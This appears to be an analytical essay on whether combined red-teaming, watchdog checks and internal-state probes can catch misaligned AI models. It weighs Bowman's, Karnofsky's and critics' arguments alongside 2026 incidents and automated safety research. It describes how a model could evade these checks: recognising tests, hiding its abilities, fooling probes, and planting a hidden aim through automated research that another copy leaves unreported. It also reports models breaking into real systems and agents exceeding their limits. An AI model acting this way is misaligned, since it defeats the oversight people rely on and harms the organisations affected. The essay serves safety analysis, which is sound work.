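Different measures can share a weakness. Suppose one misaligned model in ten recognises every test and gets past red-teaming, watchdogs and probes alike, while each measure independently misses 30 per cent of the rest. Together, the measures miss about 12 per cent of all misaligned models. Halving the 30 per cent miss rate for all three lowers the total only to 10.3 per cent, while halving the share of models that recognise the tests lowers it to 7.6 per cent.

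| Common cause | Effect on red-teaming | Effect on checks and balances | Effect on reading internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises tests | It behaves well on the red team's inputs | Watchdogs see only good behaviour during tests | Readings taken during tests may contain no sign of a plan |
| The model is far more capable than its supervisors | The staged situations don't convince it | People can't judge the arguments | It may be able to control what a probe reads |
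| Developers have trained on a detector | A search that uses the detector finds nothing | Watchdogs that rely on the detector repeat its errors | The detector no longer gives independent evidence |
| Nobody has thought of the situation | No input covers it | No planted fault resembles it | The probe's examples don't include it |

Some of these causes do more damage than others. A model that recognises tests can still reveal its misalignment in real use, and a probe may detect that it recognises a test. A spoiled detector matters less if the developers have held back an unrelated one. A large gap in capability between a model and its supervisors is worse because it affects all three measures and makes the other problems harder to notice. In his 2022 nearcast, Karnofsky expected none of his measures to work if a developer's systems were sufficiently powerful relative to their supervisors.

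The last row has a recent example. In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured hacking tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that directly target this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. The new test may catch the next model that does the same thing, but Anthropic added it only after seeing the failure. Anthropic found no single root cause, though the biased reasoning it studied had become less common in its newer models, which it suspects is due to changes in its training environments.

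### The case for many imperfect defences

*Putting up Bumpers* (Sam Bowman, Anthropic, 2025) makes the fullest case for relying on a combination of measures. Bowman thinks developers probably won't understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular attempt will work. But he thinks they can probably detect a failure before it does irreversible harm, and that existing training methods can produce an aligned model if developers can correct their mistakes.

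Bowman doesn't think any single detection method is robust enough to rely on, but he expects about half a dozen together, each built to a high standard, to catch any dangerous misalignment in early systems of roughly expert ability. To evade them all, a model would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its written reasoning or in the internal features people can read, even while red-teamers altered its inputs and activations. It would also have to tell real opportunities from many staged ones, and do all this without much more hidden reasoning than 2025 models could manage.

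This is a good argument against expecting one trick to defeat everything, but some of the obstacles have become smaller. GPT-6 Astra often recognises tests, and it reveals less in its written reasoning than its predecessor did and relies on that reasoning less. Bowman also wrote that essentially no naturally occurring misalignment had clearly been beyond what thorough testing could catch. The 2026 break-ins don't quite contradict him, because the test Anthropic added afterwards might have caught them, but they show that a company committed to this approach can still lack the test it needs.

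Bowman accepts that his plan gives up on highly confident arguments for safety. Many warning signs will be ambiguous, since no sharp line separates a mistake from a deliberate pattern, and researchers lose information when they translate activations into a concept such as "goal". He recommends investigating any sign that leads well-informed experts to think there is even a small chance that the model is severely misaligned.

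He also wants developers to test the defences in combination. A red team that knows every defence would build a misaligned model designed to survive all of them and then take a simulated harmful action. If the model succeeds, the developers have found a weakness, but its failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a different misaligned model might have succeeded. Anthropic's trial of its release audit on planted saboteurs was a step in this direction, but nobody had trained those saboteurs to evade the audit.

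### Why critics expect the defences to fail

Alex Flint answered Karnofsky in 2022 by comparing the plan with human institutions. Employers already try to learn what motivates a person, much as researchers hope to read a model's internal states. They also restrict what people may do and divide power among departments and review boards. Flint argues that institutions built with these tools have together produced a world in which the risk of human extinction is rising. He compares the plan to using the same methods that have failed to stop the leaks on a sinking ship to organise new, highly intelligent passengers. He would prefer a theory of trustworthiness that could guide the design of both single AI systems and groups of them.

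The comparison leaves out some advantages that developers have. They can restore a model to an earlier state, test it with the same temptation 10,000 times, and record all its internal signals, while a company can't do the equivalent with an employee. Flint also judges institutions by their combined effect on the world, which doesn't show how well an audit works inside one company. Still, adding more AI systems can create problems. In another study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. The result may not apply to a group of watchdogs, which has a different task, but developers shouldn't assume that a group will behave at least as well as its members.

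Karnofsky drew a more hopeful lesson from history in 2023, writing that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up. His examples of success included the eradication of smallpox. A bed net with large holes may still keep someone from getting malaria, especially if mosquitoes arrive at random. A capable model that searches for the holes is more dangerous, so the analogy works best for models that misbehave without planning to evade their supervisors.

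Yudkowsky thinks capable systems will find the gaps in these defences. He argued in 2022 that rapid gains in capability may simultaneously break many of the conditions that alignment methods depend on. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made a similar argument in discussions with Karnofsky, including that even human-level abilities are hard to obtain without ambitious, misaligned aims. On this view, a good record on weaker systems is little guide to what will happen after such gains, and adding a fourth defence of the same kind would hardly help, because the same general ability lets a model recognise a test, mislead a judge and find a gap in a detector.

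Karnofsky answers that if a new method suddenly makes very powerful systems possible, developers could run it with little computing power and so get a system only slightly stronger than the ones they already trust. He adds that progress might increase the number of human-level systems faster than the ability of each one, which would be easier to manage. He could imagine being about 70 per cent confident of Soares's view after much more thought, but not certain of it. Limiting computing power in this way depends on developers noticing how strong a method is before they run it at full scale, and a model that conceals its abilities could make that difficult.

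People who accept the general approach still disagree widely about the odds. In a 2023 talk, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research described a similar plan in which AI systems help grade other systems and developers stage opportunities for AI systems to misbehave. He put the chance of a takeover at 10 to 20 per cent if companies followed the plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years. He called this risk unacceptable and recommended the plan only for developers already in dire circumstances. Lifland gave Karnofsky's imaginary company a 25 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and Siegmann gave it 56 per cent. These are personal judgements, and no experiment so far would require any of the three to change their estimate much.

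By February 2026, Karnofsky, then working at Anthropic, put more emphasis on what developers might never find out. He wrote that some of the main risks may not appear until systems are highly advanced, which makes them hard to study beforehand. He added that developers may end up with only an educated guess about how large the risk is. He still saw a real chance of a much better outcome, partly because AI systems might greatly speed up safety research.

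### Automated researchers

AI systems have begun to do some of that research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that finds ways to train away a model's safety failures with little human help. The agent reduced flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak. In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger study in which Claude looked for training methods to correct ten such failures. For each failure, Claude found a method that improved the targeted safety score without reducing the model's abilities.

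The study combined several parts of the approach. Claude proposed a method, trained a model with it, measured the result and tried again. The researchers then tested the best methods on safety benchmarks they had withheld and on Petri, the tool that runs long test conversations. The improvements held up on both, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had worked with. The withheld tests were needed because trial and error could have found methods that suited only one benchmark.

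For deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 per cent. Anthropic's technical account defines the gap as the distance from the model's starting score to a perfect one. With a starting score of s₀, a final score of s₁ and a perfect score of 1, the share closed is

(s₁ − s₀)/(1 − s₀).

If a model was honest in 60 per cent of cases at first, closing 85 per cent of the gap to full honesty would raise that to 94 per cent, and closing 20 per cent would raise it to 68 per cent. Part of Claude's advantage may come from the number of attempts it made, since it improved its methods through repeated testing.

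These results are encouraging for failures developers can already measure. A hidden aim is harder to remove, because there may be no score for an automated researcher to improve. The method also requires trusting the automated researcher. A misaligned Claude could propose training that improves every benchmark but leaves its own aim in the next model, and another copy of Claude checking the work might have the same reasons not to report this. People and unrelated systems still need to examine a sample of the work, including the tests that decide whether it succeeded.

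### Are current systems still "human-level-ish"?

The same study bears on whether Karnofsky's condition still holds, because Claude did better than experienced researchers at one part of alignment research. Anthropic reports a similar result from another study, in which autonomous agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. That problem is a small version of people supervising AI systems more capable than they are.

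The evidence is uneven on the abilities that matter most to the three measures. Leading models recognise many tests, which already weakens red-teaming. AI systems can out-persuade expert debaters in conversation, but judges still benefit from debate in some settings. Models have learned to evade probes when training rewarded it, but this is different from a model deciding to disguise its activations to protect an aim. The condition therefore seems weakest for red-teaming and strongest for reading internal states, though the judgement about internal states rests partly on a lack of evidence.

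Bowman expects his approach to start failing when systems become substantially better than people at reasoning, especially about AI safety. He suggests looking for that point with capability tests, red-teaming and warning signs from earlier models. Those tests can miss it if a model conceals its abilities. A developer could set the limit early, for example by requiring new defences once AI systems regularly find weaknesses that its own experts had missed in the existing ones. But by then the developer may depend on those same systems to build the new defences.

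### Stating how much risk remains

Developers have to turn all this evidence into a decision. They can write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system meets a stated standard of safety, or a risk report, which describes the current level of risk, whatever it is. Anthropic moved towards risk reports in February 2026. Karnofsky, who led the change, thought it would be easier to be honest in a document whose conclusion didn't automatically trigger a severe penalty for the company. Under the earlier policy, he had felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities or that the protections would be strong enough, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

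A safety case based on the three measures can't simply multiply their miss rates. The developer would have to show how often all of them fail together, which takes many misaligned models with known aims. If the whole combination catches every one of n independent test models, the highest joint miss rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

To establish a joint miss rate below 1 per cent, the developer needs about 300 test models and no failures. AuditBench has 56 models, and a perfect result on them would still be consistent with a miss rate of about 5 per cent. The models share only 14 hidden behaviours, and if only those count as independent cases, the figure rises to about 19 per cent. Both figures also assume that planted behaviours resemble an aim that arises during ordinary training. The developer therefore cannot yet make a numerical safety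 case for an unknown aim, and a rating of "low risk" has to rest on judgements about what a model can do and what it has had the opportunity to do.

A company can state those judgements openly in a risk report, but nothing requires it to act on them. A safety case can stop a release if the argument fails, but this gives its writers a reason to make the argument succeed. Outside reviewers would help with both problems if they had enough access to run their own tests. Anthropic's new policy also moves towards external review, which Karnofsky describes as still quite experimental.

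### Will developers pay for caution?

Karnofsky expected ordinary business reasons to support much of this work, but he thought a careful company should go well beyond what a useful product requires. Running a probe or an AI auditor can be fairly cheap, but acting on what it finds may cause long delays. Suppose each attempt to train and audit a model takes six weeks and one attempt in four passes. The company would need four attempts on average, or about 24 weeks, which would use up nearly all of a six-month lead over its rivals. Bowman acknowledges that his plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time.

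Anthropic's 2026 policy change shows how competition can weaken a promise of caution. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy set out which protections Anthropic would need at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. The new version drops that commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company abandoned many earlier promises, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. He says the company argued that keeping that promise wouldn't make the world safer while others competed.

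Karnofsky defends the change on its merits. He believed that at least some rivals would treat one company's pause as an opportunity, and he saw no plausible way to meet the old policy's future security requirements without drastically slowing development, perhaps for years. He also thinks companies work hardest towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Claude more resistant to certain jailbreaks, which took work from many parts of the company. Red-teaming, audits and probes seem to be goals of this kind, since a company can improve them without stopping development. But the argument is less reassuring when an audit finds something serious and the only adequate response is to stop. Karnofsky agrees that the world can't leave this to the companies.

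OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that a company will sometimes make large sacrifices without being forced to. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August, announced a broader pause in September, and gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In each case, though, it was responding to a visible failure, such as agents that had acted outside their limits or a model that scored badly on safety tests. The three measures will often produce weaker evidence, such as a probe that fires for unclear reasons or a watchdog's warning that nobody else confirms. Karnofsky describes a wide grey zone in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but can't persuade others that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still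 had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic could manage stronger protections, but a company that had to abandon a model on equally uncertain evidence would give up far more.
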